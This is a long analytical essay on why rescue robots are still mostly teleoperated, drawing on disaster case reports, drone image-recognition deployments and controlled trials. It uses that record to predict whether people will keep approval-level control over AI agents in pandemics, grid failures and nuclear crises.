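# What rescue robotics' resistance to autonomy predicts for AI in rare high-stakes emergencies

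## The prediction and the terms it uses

Rescue robotics is the engineering of robots for places too dangerous or narrow for people, such as collapsed buildings, mines, burning factories and damaged nuclear plants. In one of its first widely known deployments, crews sent small robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center in September 2001. According to *Trial by Fire* (2004), by the roboticist Robin Murphy, operators teleoperated all of them, meaning they steered each robot moment by moment over a data link.

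Laboratories have since built robots that map, navigate and search on their own, but little of this autonomy has been used at disaster sites. In *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, Schneider and Wildermuth (2016) found only teleoperation and partial autonomy in practice, and higher autonomy only in experimental systems. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025), most of the participating emergency workers, who came from eight countries, still felt that few deployed robots could operate fully autonomously.

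Four features of the work might explain this. Crews rarely rehearse with the machines, the tests bear little resemblance to the real event, someone is accountable for the outcome, and the machines are seldom used. If these conditions keep a person at the controls, they should also keep people in control of AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take a series of actions through tools, in any other emergency where the conditions hold. Pandemics, grid failures and nuclear crises are the obvious candidates.

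### A version that can fail

Almost no evidence could disprove a loose version of this prediction, so it needs a stricter one. In any type of emergency where the four conditions hold about as strongly as they do in rescue robotics, the organisation in charge will keep any AI agent it uses under close human control until the end of 2031. Close human control means that a person must approve each consequential action before it happens. An action is consequential if it puts lives or an essential service at risk, or if nobody can quickly undo it. Examples include cutting power to a district and ordering a quarantine.

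A single standing order could count against this prediction. For example, the prediction would be wrong about a grid operator that authorised an agent to disconnect districts during a blackout without anyone's approval, even though its staff hardly ever drilled with the agent and had never used it in a real blackout. Control should also loosen where the conditions ease, such as when an agency drills monthly or uses the agent every day. If control stays just as tight there, something other than the four conditions is the cause.

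If an organisation kept people in control only by never switching the agent on, that would be very weak support for the prediction. Rescue robthe same way can go unused. *Zephyron* (2026), a robot design paper, cites a report from the German Rescue Robotics Center that available equipment could go unused when no suitably trained operator was there.

### The four conditions and how to measure them

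Scarce rehearsal is the easiest of these terms to measure, by counting the drills each year in which the people who would be on duty use the actual system. Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) describe such a drill in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*. They joined a five-day exercise at KHG, the organisation that the German nuclear industry set up to respond to accidents. Three trainees each drove a robot through a mock contaminated room, opened a door, and put a battery-sized object into a shielded container. The runs averaged about 65 minutes, and two of the three trainees needed extra help.

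This condition could favor either less autonomy or more. An operator who has never watched a machine act alone has little basis for letting it do so, but an operator with little practice also drives badly, which is an argument for handing over more control. Chiou and colleagues traced most of the lost performance to the operator's mental load.

The second condition concerns representative tests, those whose situations occur in about the proportions in which the real emergency would present them. One way to measure the match is to sort situations into kinds and compare shares. If kind *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the test and *q*ᵢ of real events, the overlap is

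Σ min(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ),

which equals 1 for identical proportions and 0 when test and event have nothing in common. As an invented example, take a test course that is 80% clear corridor and 20% rubble, and a real site that is 30% corridor and 70% rubble. The overlap is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. The weak spot is *q*, because with few past events nobody knows the real proportions well. In an interview, Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Robin Murphy* (2025), Murphy puts the problem bluntly: "You can't even simulate the range of things that we continue to encounter."

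Accountability here means that a law, a licence or an emergency plan names a person who must answer for the particular action. KHG, for example, appoints a head of operation who is responsible for the crew, the equipment and the plan, and who may step in during a robot's task. The measure is yes-or-no and fairly blunt. Nearly every organisation has someone in charge of something, so the measure can distinguish between emergencies only if the named person must answer for the specific action, such as opening a particular valve.

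Low volume means few uses per year. Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014) gives 34 incidents with documented robot use between 2001 and 2013, or fewer than three a year. For COVID-19, by contrast, Murphy (2021), in *An Analysis of International Use of Robots for COVID-19*, counted 338 instances in 48 countries within twelve months. Existing robots accounted for more than 78% of them. That fits her older finding, which *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020) repeats, that responders in a disaster mostly use robots they were already using, because they have no time to learn an unfamiliar machine during the response.

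So the count has to include ordinary days, which makes volume hard to define for general-purpose AI, meaning a model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. A health agency might use such a model every day to draft letters but never to allocate ventilators. For the prediction, only uses on the same task, or one very close to it, should count. People may still trust the model with ventilators because they have used it for letters.

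### Levels of control

Scales of autonomy are older than rescue robots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation, through the levels of driving automation, to AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The levels that matter here correspond only roughly to those five.

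| Level | Who does what | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues | Close human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A person steers the machine moment by moment | Operator | Yes |
| Approval of each consequential action | The agent plans and prepares; a person approves before anything consequential happens | Operator to approver | Yes |
| Directed autonomy | The machine chooses its own movements; a person sets priorities and can take over | Collaborator | Only if a person also approves each consequential action |
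| Full autonomy | The machine completes the task alone; a person can at most watch or switch it off | Observer | No |

The second row shows that an agent can do nearly everything by itself, at the fourth of the five levels, and still be under close human control, provided it stops for approval before every consequential action. But Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential, so the control is only as good as the list of actions that require approval.

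People disagree about whether autonomy follows from ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy come with more capable AI. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, since developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. Rescue robotics supports their view. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) notes that robots at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 had various autonomous functions, but responders drove them by hand for lack of trust. Better models alone would therefore not refute the prediction, because somebody would still have to decide to let them act.

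Formal control is the right to approve or stop an action. Effective control also requires the time, information and skill to judge it. An engineer with ten seconds to approve forty switching steps has formal control but hardly any effective control. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, the overseer needs causal power (an available action that changes the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what an intervention would do), self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). A stop button that doesn't work gives only what they call a pseudo-option. The advice to interface designers in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which comes mainly from workshops and research on work design, agrees with these four requirements.

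The prediction concerns formal control, because outsiders can check it by reading a written procedure. Measuring effective control takes an experiment, such as planting faulty recommendations in a drill and counting how many the approver catches. The prediction could therefore come true even if approvers accepted every recommendation without scrutiny, and emergency response would then be much less safe than it looked.

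### Four jobs

The phrase "using AI in an emergency" covers at least four jobs: gathering information, forecasting, recommending, and carrying out an action. This list adapts the one in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who separated information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection, and action implementation. Forecasting is narrower than their "analysis", but it is the part of analysis that people mostly want from AI in emergencies. One system can do all four jobs, with a different degree of autonomy in each.

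People don't always automate the early steps of a job, such as gathering information, before the final step of acting. *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response* (2020) covers 203 uses of robots during the pandemic: 105 by teleoperation, 74 by automation, and 24 in which the robot did only a portion of the mission by itself. People teleoperated the robots that gathered information by looking for infected people or monitoring traffic, while the robots that acted, by disinfecting treatment areas or dispensing meals and prescriptions, had some autonomy. A missed patch of floor probably does less harm than a missed infection, so the harm a mistake could do seems to matter more than where the step falls in the sequence.

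The prediction applies only to consequential actions within the fourth job. An agent that forecasts hospital admissions unsupervised overnight doesn't contradict it. Recommending is the borderline case, because a recommendation is effectively the decision if the official who receives it has no time to question it.

### Two kinds of nuclear crisis

"Nuclear crisis" can mean a confrontation between nuclear-armed states, in which leaders weigh threats, alerts and possibly the use of weapons. It can also mean a reactor accident, in which crews try to cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material. The two differ on nearly every condition. A reactor has a known layout and physics that engineers can model, while a confrontation has an opponent who reacts. For reactor accidents, KHG keeps a team on call around the clock and trains about 140 more people from service companies. The person accountable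 is a plant manager or regulator in a reactor accident, and a head of government in a confrontation.

Rescue robots have already worked at a reactor accident, so the analogy is close for that kind of crisis. It is weaker for a confrontation, where an agent would be reading intelligence and advising leaders, not driving a tracked vehicle up a staircase. Evidence about one kind of crisis shouldn't count as evidence about the other.

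### What the analogy needs

The argument works only if the four conditions actually cause the close control of rescue robots, the other emergency has the same conditions, and nothing there pushes harder toward autonomy, such as a need to act faster than any person can. Collapsed buildings and pandemics are both rare, frightening and chaotic, but those similarities don't show that people will treat machines the same way in both.

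The causal claim is the weakest part, because rescue robotics' resistance to autonomy has many other possible explanations. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin give three: disaster sites are unstructured and keep changing, the work needs human abilities such as judging whether a victim is alive, and industries with much to lose distrust autonomous systems. The third overlaps with the demand for accountability. The first two would still apply if crews drilled every week.

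Teams also teleoperate robots for more mundane reasons. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark et al., 2026) describes a robot that opened a valve at a German chemical plant in 2024 to avert an explosion. The team had a box of sensors and assistance software for the robot but didn't use it, because it had no protection against corrosive air and needed a Wi-Fi link that they couldn't set up over the safety distance in the time available. An agent running in a data centre has neither problem. If practical problems like these explain most teleoperation, the pattern won't carry over to AI agents.

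To tell these explanations apart, we need cases where only one factor changes. The COVID-19 robots were more familiar machines, and many worked with some autonomy. But hospital corridors are also flatter than rubble, so familiarity may explain little of that autonomy.

Even a sound forecast of how much control people will keep would not settle how much they should keep, which depends on which arrangement does less harm. The two can differ, as KHG's practice illustrates. KHG teleoperates its whole fleet, but the researchers who trained there recommend letting control pass back and forth between operator and robot, because manual driving wears the operator down. They may be right even if KHG continues to teleoperate every robot.

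Several kinds of evidence bear on both questions. Case reports from disasters record what crews did and sometimes why, but a disaster can't be repeated to compare different approaches. Controlled trials allow that comparison. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compares robots with and without human help over 16 search missions, though on a course built for the purpose. Statistics can estimate how many uses it takes to show that a failure is rare. Automatic protection systems, which carry out a fixed action when a measured value crosses a preset limit, show where people already let machines act without human approval. AI forecasts can be checked against what happened in past epidemics, but this tests only forecasting, not acting. Simulations of power grids and nuclear confrontations can include catastrophes that nobody would stage, but they leave out whatever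 their designers didn't think of. Laws, public commitments and surveys are the most direct evidence on formal control, but they show much less about effective control. Everyday work with general-purpose agents shows whether people exercise less control over a system as they get used to it, at least when the stakes are ordinary.

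## Case reports from disasters where rescue robots were used

The most direct evidence about why people keep steering rescue robots comes from the crews who took them to disasters. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, a 2016 post from Murphy's Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), reports that robots went to 49 disasters in 17 countries in the fifteen years after the World Trade Center attack, with ground robots at 24 of them. Few of these deployments have a public account of why the crew chose one form of control over another. The four below span 23 years and differ in how much autonomy the crew could have used.

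### World Trade Center, 2001

The robots had to look into voids in the rubble that were too small, too hot or too unstable for people and dogs. Rescuers hoped to find survivors, or at least a quicker way down to the basement, where survivors were most likely to be. Murphy, who led one of the four robot teams, records eight call-outs in the first eleven days. Crews used the robots on four of these call-outs and searched eight voids, for an average of just under seven minutes each.

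She gives three reasons for the teleoperation: the rubble was unexpectedly complex, the sensors were too limited, and rescuers didn't accept autonomy. Judging from her technical details, a simpler reason is that none of the three models used on the pile had an interface through which a computer could drive it. Her own team had once built one for the smaller robots, but it had broken and nobody had replaced it. Another robot, the Packbot, carried a computer but had no software for autonomous control, and the federal task forces turned it down anyway because it was obviously still a prototype. Software for its predecessor could make maps, right an overturned robot, and detect skin colour, heat and movement, but it didn't transfer readily to the Packbot.

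Rescuers on the pile never had to decide whether to trust an autonomous robot, because the robots' hardware ruled out full autonomy. Murphy says the rescuers did distrust full autonomy.

Her account describes both scarce rehearsal and unrepresentative tests. The task forces hadn't known about the robots beforehand, and rescuers who might have to take one into a dangerous void got hasty training near the site. The voids were also far more demanding than the standard test course the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed for robot competitions. Accountability influenced the choice of robot. Each task force was responsible for the safety of the civilian crews it took along and could decide to have its own people run the robots, so it tended to pick machines that were easy to operate.

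The search was unreliable even under close human control. One camera view showed three sets of human remains, but the searchers on site identified only one, despite watching it repeatedly. Fire-rescue staff in Florida later noticed the others on videotape. For the near term, Murphy recommended that people keep driving the robots and have software to help them see.

### Crandall Canyon, 2007

In August 2007 the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah collapsed, killing six miners and then three rescue workers. Cleaner's *deep reconnaissance* (2008) describes the robot that a Canadian firm, Inuktun, adapted for the search. Rescuers had already lowered cameras down boreholes but wanted a better view, so they needed a robot that could descend more than a mile through a nine-inch hole, survive the landing, and then crawl 300 feet. CRASAR's *Chile Mine Disaster, Trapped Victims, and Survivor Buddy*,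 a post on the 2010 Chilean mine collapse, still gives nine inches as the narrowest hole that would take a waterproof robot able to work in drilling mud.

After the Utah mine collapse, operators ran the tethered robot by remote control, and it achieved very little. Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse* reports that a $35,000 robot ended up permanently stuck 52 feet below the surface, even after workers had struck the blockage with a 400-pound chisel. A later Scientific American article adds that only one mobile robot reached the mine floor, and debris stopped it after a couple of metres.

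Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone considered autonomy and rejected it. The robot barely fitted the hole, and a member of its team believed they could have designed a better robot with more time. Navigation software wouldn't have freed a robot wedged in rock. The case is good evidence about how boreholes and deadlines limit rescue robots, but it provides almost no evidence about trust in autonomy.

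### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down, and crews needed machines to work where the radiation was too high for people. The roboticist Hajime Asama describes concrete pumps that sprayed water onto the reactor buildings while operators guided the boom wirelessly, using a camera at its tip. Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada (2012) report in *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* that unmanned construction machines and foreign robots surveyed and cleared the ground outside. Robots called Quince and JAEA-3 explored the interiors. Quince's jobs included sampling dust in unit 2 and checking the condition of the unit 3 building (Nuclear Engineering International, 2012).

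Chiou and colleagues claim that responders distrusted the robots' autonomous functions, citing a field report, *Emergency response to the nuclear accident* (Yoshida, Kawatsuma and colleagues, 2012). They also report that the operators were plant workers with only brief training, who drove the robots for hours at a time in protective suits while their radiation alarms went off.

Murphy gives a slightly different version in *Transitioning to Autonomy* (2015), a talk for NASA. One slide is titled "Operators Turned Off Autonomy At Fukushima", with no further detail. Much of the talk is about small drones, and *Robots to the rescue*, from the US National Science Foundation, mentions that she was on a team that flew drones at the plant, so she may mean different machines from the ones Chiou and colleagues have in mind. It matters whether the operators tried the functions and switched them off or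 never tried them, because only in the first case were they judging from experience rather than reputation.

This is the only one of the four deployments where crews reportedly had autonomous functions available and chose not to use them. That makes it the most informative case for AI agents, but it is also the least well explained. Their distrust could have come from lack of practice, from tests in easier conditions, or from fear of blame. They could also have judged correctly that the functions would fail in a wrecked reactor building.

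### A German chemical plant, 2024

The newest case is much better documented. Two weeks after a fire at a chemical plant in November 2024, a damaged reactor turned out to contain a highly explosive gas that a jolt could set off. The plant halted production and kept everyone about 200 metres away. The plan was to make the gas harmless by letting in an inert gas. This required turning a valve beside the reactor by at least 45 degrees, which might itself set off an explosion.

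Lichtenfeld and colleagues, who published their account in 2026, chose a commercial tracked robot compact enough for the narrow stairwell. The sensor box that they left unused was a research module with depth and thermal cameras, a laser scanner, and computers whose software helps the operator search and explore. They took it off the robot for a series of connected reasons:

1. The module communicated with the operator's station over Wi-Fi, and the operators had to stay more than 200 metres away.
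2. Brick walls reinforced with steel weakened the signal, and nobody could enter the building to improve it. The team couldn't set up a Wi-Fi link over that distance in the time available.
3. The manufacturer's own radio could cover the distance with the help of two repeaters on nearby roofs. But it had little bandwidth and a closed interface, so it carried only basic video and control signals, and nothing from the module.
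4. The module had no protection against corrosive air, rain or firefighting water. Without a link it couldn't help the operators, and the building might have destroyed it.

That left the operators with three cameras and a display of the robot's joint positions. They practised on a similar valve in another building and found that the robot could reach it only by propping itself up on its flippers, at the risk of tipping over. The company's locksmith shop then built an extension for the arm, with a loop of stiff metal rope at the end. The loop could pull the lever round even if the operator was slightly off, whereas a rigid gripper would have needed an exact grasp and path.

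On the day, the operators drove the robot for about ten minutes through dim light and debris. A member of the plant's crisis team watched with them, confirmed that they had found the right reactor, and helped them pick the right valve. They used the loop to turn the valve. A drone outside the building then filmed a flowmeter, which showed that the inert gas was flowing.

This crew's rehearsal had resembled the job fairly closely. Under the four-conditions account, that should have loosened control a little, but the missing link made that impossible. The team would have liked more autonomy. Lichtenfeld and colleagues write that, since they knew where the reactor was, it would have been particularly useful to mark points on a map and let the robot drive itself there. But they warn that research software can't guarantee reliable operation, and that image recognition would probably do worse on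 burned and deformed objects, which rarely appear in its training data.

### Murphy's "off-normal" conditions

In lecture slides from about 2019, *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, Murphy offers a general account of why emergencies are so hard on operators. Five things can depart from normal, or become "off-normal":

- the robot, if it's a different model or carries a new payload;
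- the mission, if nobody has trained for the task;
- the robot's surroundings, if they are more cluttered, damaged or confined than usual;
- the operator, who may be out of practice, exhausted, under pressure or distrustful after a bad experience;
- the operator's surroundings, if the crew has to work somewhere new or cramped, or in unfamiliar protective gear.

Murphy calls the use novel if any of the five factors changes, and an emergency if the operator's capacity has dropped, whatever happens to the other four. Her reasoning is that watching the display, doing the task and working with a team all add to the operator's mental workload. Unfamiliar conditions demand more attention, while lack of sleep and worry reduce the attention available, and errors become likely once the work requires more attention than the operator has. By her count, only the robot was normal at Fukushima. The mission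 and both sets of surroundings were different, and the operators had to cope with jet lag, stress, protective gear and a major second earthquake.

Murphy reports that overloaded operators "turn off the autonomy", even though it could take some of the work off them. In her view, autonomy helps only if it is reliable and predictable, covers the whole task and not just the easy part, lets the operator see what it is doing, and gives some indication of whether it will succeed. Her NASA talk gives part of the reason. Experiments since the 1970s have shown that people often fail to take over smoothly when automation breaks down. If a function handles only the easy part and then stops, an operator who is no longer paying attention must suddenly take over.

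The account overlaps with two of the four conditions, because scarce rehearsal leaves operators rusty and changed surroundings make a test unrepresentative. Accountability is not among the five factors, though the operator's worry about consequences comes closest.

Hurricane Harvey in 2017 is one of her four examples of autonomy that should have helped and didn't, but it doesn't fit well. The robots, missions and surroundings were all familiar, and the operators were only tired, a bit rusty and under pressure over costs. If she is right about Harvey, familiarity isn't enough for autonomy to help, and reliability has to be a separate requirement.

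Most of this applies to AI agents with little change. During an epidemic, a hospital might switch to a new model version, give it a task outside its daily use, feed it data unlike its training data, and leave a duty officer on her third night shift in charge of it. Four of the five factors would then be off-normal.

### Software that reads drone images

Image recognition makes it possible to look at the software separately, because a program that labels photographs can't get stuck in the mud.

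After the Blanco River in Texas flooded in 2015, 21 people were missing along five miles of river and flood plain. NSF reports that one 20-minute drone flight produced more than 800 photographs and that each took at least a minute to inspect, so checking the photographs from a single flight took more than 13 hours. Murphy's students wrote programs to find debris that might have a body nearby, and researchers at the University of Maryland designed a system to find debris piles big enough to hide a body. NSF's account is hopeful, but Murphy's later slides show the Blanco River in June 2015 next to Camp Creek Lake in February 2019 under the heading "Didn't Work: Different seasons, different vegetation". Both accounts could be true if the software worked on the scenery it was built for and then failed in winter.

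In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) addressed this weakness by testing their models on disasters that were not in the training data, as a new disaster would not be in a real response. They trained the models to sort buildings into five classes of damage, using 17,624 labelled buildings from six disasters, and tested them on 4,092 buildings from four other disasters, including a tornado outbreak and a wildfire.

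They scored the models by macro F1. For each damage class, precision *P* is the share of the buildings given that label that deserve it, and recall *R* is the share of the buildings in that class that the model finds. The F1 score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro F1 is its average over the five classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The best model reached 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing. That is well above chance, but it still means many wrong labels.

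During Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, this model assessed 415 buildings in Florida in about 18 minutes. Members of the research team checked every output before emergency managers received it. Manzini and colleagues see no practical alternative to these checks for now, because disasters by their nature produce data unlike the training data. But they want to stop relying on their own staff to do them, since those people may not be available in the next disaster.

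The checks were useful at Dekle Beach, where the wireless connection was so limited that the crew shrank the images before sending them (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Research Directions*). The researchers judged the model's output invalid and withheld it. When they later got the full-size images, 82.6% of the labels came out differently. In another comparison, building outlines misaligned with the photographs changed 39.1% of the labels. The imagery generally took about a day to reach the researchers, so finishing the computing in 18 minutes saved less time than it might have.

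Practitioners checked the results less evenly when a related model marked damaged roads after the same two hurricanes. They inspected its damage warnings at once but largely ignored the roads it labelled clear, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025). They would probably have missed a blocked road that the model had labelled clear, even though they had formal control over both kinds of label.

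Acceptance has since grown quickly. *CURSE'26*, a 2026 exercise, trained 23 drone teams from two US states to use automated damage assessment as standard procedure for the coming hurricane season. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) calls the practice "operationally normalized and accepted". But the exercise images, unlike those from past disasters, showed little damage, so they were of doubtful value for evaluating the software. Acceptance also does not necessarily depend on accuracy. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners, the group asked only one question about how well the model performed.

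Drone searches for people have the same problem, but worse. *AegisBench* (2026) notes that no earlier benchmark had systematically tested person detectors in the visual conditions of the disasters where crews use drones. In low light, none of the three detector designs it tested found anyone in either of two datasets.

This doesn't contradict the prediction, because a damage label is information, not a consequential action. But it suggests that rare use and poor tests don't stop responders from adopting software that sorts pictures when someone can still look at them.

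### The wish to look around

According to CRASAR, responders prefer teleoperation because they want to see what the robot sees and change the plan on the spot, since time is short and every disaster contains a surprise. This explanation doesn't depend on any of the four conditions. Before 2001, researchers assumed that responders would give a robot a task and wait for it to come back, and that teleoperation was a stopgap until somebody wrote the right programs. Murphy now considers teleoperation the preferred mode for almost every response task, even with drones and boats.

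If people stay at the controls because they lack practice, monthly exercises should make them more willing to give up some control. On this rival account, they stay simply because they want to look around, so exercises should make little difference. Disasters surprise even people who have practiced.

The wish to look fits the World Trade Center well, since crews there were searching without knowing what they would find, and a void might need only a few minutes' attention. It fits the chemical plant poorly. The team knew which reactor they wanted and what they had to do to the valve, and they would gladly have let the robot drive itself there. The COVID-19 robots likewise had more autonomy for disinfecting than for searching. So the wish to look seems to explain why people keep control of a search better than it explains why they keep control when carrying out a settled plan.

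That limits what it can predict for AI agents. An epidemiologist may well want to interrupt an agent and send it to investigate an odd cluster of cases, but she can do that without approving each of its steps. Wanting to investigate such surprises is a reason to keep agents interruptible, but it is a reason for close human control only when a surprise could change the action itself, for example if the district about to lose power turns out to contain a hospital running on a failing generator.

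### Few reports, by the people who were there

These conclusions rest on a handful of accounts, most of them by participants. Murphy or her centre was involved in the responses at the World Trade Center, Crandall Canyon, Fukushima and the Blanco River, and in the response to the 2024 hurricanes. When those accounts agree about why operators keep control, the agreement partly reflects one experienced person's views. The chemical plant report is independent of her, but its authors ran the robot and develop the kind of assistance software they recommend.

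Teams write field reports only about missions they went on. There is no report when nobody calls for a robot, or when a commander briefly considers an autonomous system and chooses a search dog instead. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often responders turn autonomy down.

The most serious gap is that nobody compared an autonomous robot with a teleoperated one in the same void. We therefore don't know whether cueing software would have spotted the remains that the searchers missed.

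### Which causes carry over to software

The table sorts the causes in these accounts by whether an AI agent without a body would face them too. The last column is a judgement, not something the crews reported.

| Reported cause | Where it appeared | Does it apply to a software agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Mud, debris and narrow openings | World Trade Center, Crandall Canyon | No |
| Equipment unprotected against water or corrosive air | Chemical plant | No |
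| No interface for computer control | World Trade Center | Only if the agent can't reach the controls it needs |
| Weak or missing wireless link | World Trade Center, chemical plant, 2024 hurricanes | Partly, because data can arrive late or degraded |
| Conditions unlike the training data | Blanco River, 2024 hurricanes | Yes |
| Distrust of autonomous functions | World Trade Center, Fukushima | Yes |
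| Brief training and tired operators | World Trade Center, Fukushima | Yes, but this can also favour more autonomy |
| Wish to look and change the plan | World Trade Center and later searches | Yes, mainly for gathering information |

Radio problems are the hardest of these to classify. A bad link kept the research module off the robot at the chemical plant, but a bad link can equally be an argument for autonomy. At the World Trade Center, the only wireless robot used on the rubble pile lost its connection seven minutes into a run. It had no onboard computer that could have steered it back into range, and when its safety rope broke, the crew lost it permanently. An AI agent in a data centre doesn't have to move back into radio range, but it does depend on data sent from the field, and the shrunken images from Dekle Beach show how a physical problem can lead to a software error several steps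 later.

Physical obstacles alone can explain why people kept control of the robots at the World Trade Center, Crandall Canyon and the chemical plant. Fukushima is the only case where people apparently had a choice, and the accounts attribute their decision to distrust without explaining the distrust. These cases therefore support the prediction less strongly than 25 years of teleoperation might suggest.

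The evidence for the four conditions is also uneven. Unrepresentative tests have the best support, because they affected pure software and because Manzini and colleagues give unfamiliar data as their reason for checking every output. Scarce rehearsal appears in the reports from the World Trade Center and Fukushima, but always alongside fatigue and bad hardware. Low volume helps to explain why nobody had built a sealed module or a narrower robot in advance, but no crew gives it as a reason for keeping a person at the controls. Accountability is hardly mentioned, perhaps only because engineers write about engineering. A commander's fear of having to answer for an explosion would be more likely to appear in an inquiry or a licence condition than in a robotics paper.

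## Controlled trials of robots with and without human operators

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), Nicole Robinson and colleagues from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, sent the same robots over the same courses with and without an operator. Only 12 of their 16 missions were part of this comparison. The other four were earlier runs in Queensland caves, all with an operator in charge.

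CSIRO's team had staged the cave runs to replace a cancelled round of the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Robots had to find objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins, and the team had to report each object's position to within five metres. Over four one-hour runs, the team correctly reported 16 of 44 objects. The operators drove the robots remotely for less than nine minutes in total, to send them into new areas. The researchers thought the robots might manage without any human driving, since they had needed so little.

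### Twelve missions in six pairs

For the controlled comparison, the team laid out a course with tunnels, rocks, ramps and dead ends at a CSIRO site in Brisbane and changed it on each of three days. Each version contained 16 objects. Two expert operators each did two 30-minute runs on every version. On the first run they could direct the three or four robots however they liked, and on the second they had to let the robots explore alone.

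| Missions | Course | Objects found with an operator | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give 81 as the total for the robots alone, apparently because they count two objects from mission 8 that came too late to score.

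Robots with an operator found 90 objects, against 79 for robots without one. They found more in three of the six pairs and the same number in the other three, and seven of the eleven extra objects came from a single pair. If the operator made no difference, the same side would still find more in all three unequal pairs a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so the evidence that operators help is weaker than the totals suggest.

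In missions 1 and 2, both teams of robots found 15 objects and missed the same helmet. The robots made their fifteenth detection after 18 minutes and 30 seconds with an operator and after 27 minutes and 17 seconds without one. During the unaided run, one robot got caught on equipment and another fell over. The operator who was watching thought he might have prevented the fall by steering the robot away from a patch of grass. The delay of almost nine minutes could matter a great deal to someone trapped under rubble, but the number of objects found doesn't reflect it.

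The robots found 14 objects in mission 5 but only 7 in mission 6. The team had added an obstacle that left only a narrow way through to part of the course. One robot got past it on its own, but the software then gave it no task on the far side, and the robots found nothing new for almost 13 minutes. According to the operator, a short drive past the obstacle or a couple of waypoints would probably have solved the problem. In mission 8, on the same course, the robots found 14 objects by themselves. The operators therefore improved the score mainly by preventing an occasional very bad run, which is valuable in an emergency because there may be only one run.

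The robots also covered about 11% more ground with an operator. They had two safety incidents with an operator and three without, mostly emergency stops, in almost equal amounts of robot time. The rates were one incident per 563 minutes with an operator and one per 371 minutes without, but a difference of one incident is too small to show that operators made the robots safer.

### What the operators added

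When operators could intervene, they drove with a joystick for only about two minutes per mission. They used directed autonomy 70% of the time, for example by marking areas to search first. They also helped robots through narrow gaps, sent a second robot as a backup, and kept robots away from ground that looked dangerous. One operator used the map to work out the correct position of an object that the software had located incorrectly.

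Operators took an average of 103 seconds to look at a new detection when they were also directing the robots, and 68 seconds when they weren't. One explained that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". But the run without operator direction always came second, so the operator already knew where many of the objects were, which may account for some of the difference.

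Human intervention also did harm in a separate cave run, where operators who lacked confidence in the autonomous system took manual control, rolled the robots over and damaged them.

Each operator had done about 100 runs, yet watching the robots work alone still raised his opinion of them. One said they were "more capable than I gave them credit for", though less efficient than with his help. Both operators expected to intervene less in future, and one suggested that new operators should start by watching autonomous runs. They had worked with this system for at least two years, so their reactions are weak evidence about how a fire crew would feel. But the reactions suggest that the number of drills is an incomplete measure of rehearsal, because a person can practise driving a robot for 100 hours and still not know what it does when left alone.

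Beginners sometimes prefer autonomy to manual control. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, gave 20 people less than half an hour's training and then five runs through a simulated search site. Participants could drive with a joystick or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. They were still improving after the fifth run, and they preferred autonomy for navigation. In an older study that the paper cites, some participants rejected the autonomous modes after 20 minutes' training. Inexperienced operators therefore differ in whether they accept autonomy, at least when nobody's life is at stake.

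### People in the "autonomous" missions

Even in the autonomous condition, the robots had a lot of human help:

- The operator brought the robots to a common starting point and launched them.
- A safety observer followed each robot and could press an emergency stop.
- Staff had put the radio relays in place beforehand, because the software couldn't decide where to drop them.
- The operator reviewed every detection before submitting it, although he couldn't correct a wrong label or position.

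Most importantly, a person approved every report in both conditions, and a report was the closest thing in these missions to a consequential action. The trial therefore compares robots that people steered with robots that steered themselves. The team had set the detectors to miss as little as possible in unfamiliar surroundings, so they raised many false alarms. Nobody measured how well the robots would have done if they had submitted their own findings, but with so many false alarms they would probably have done much worse.

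The nearest equivalent among AI agents is one that investigates freely and then waits for approval. The trial gives some support to this arrangement, but we can't tell from it whether removing the approval step would be safe.

### CENTAURO, 2019

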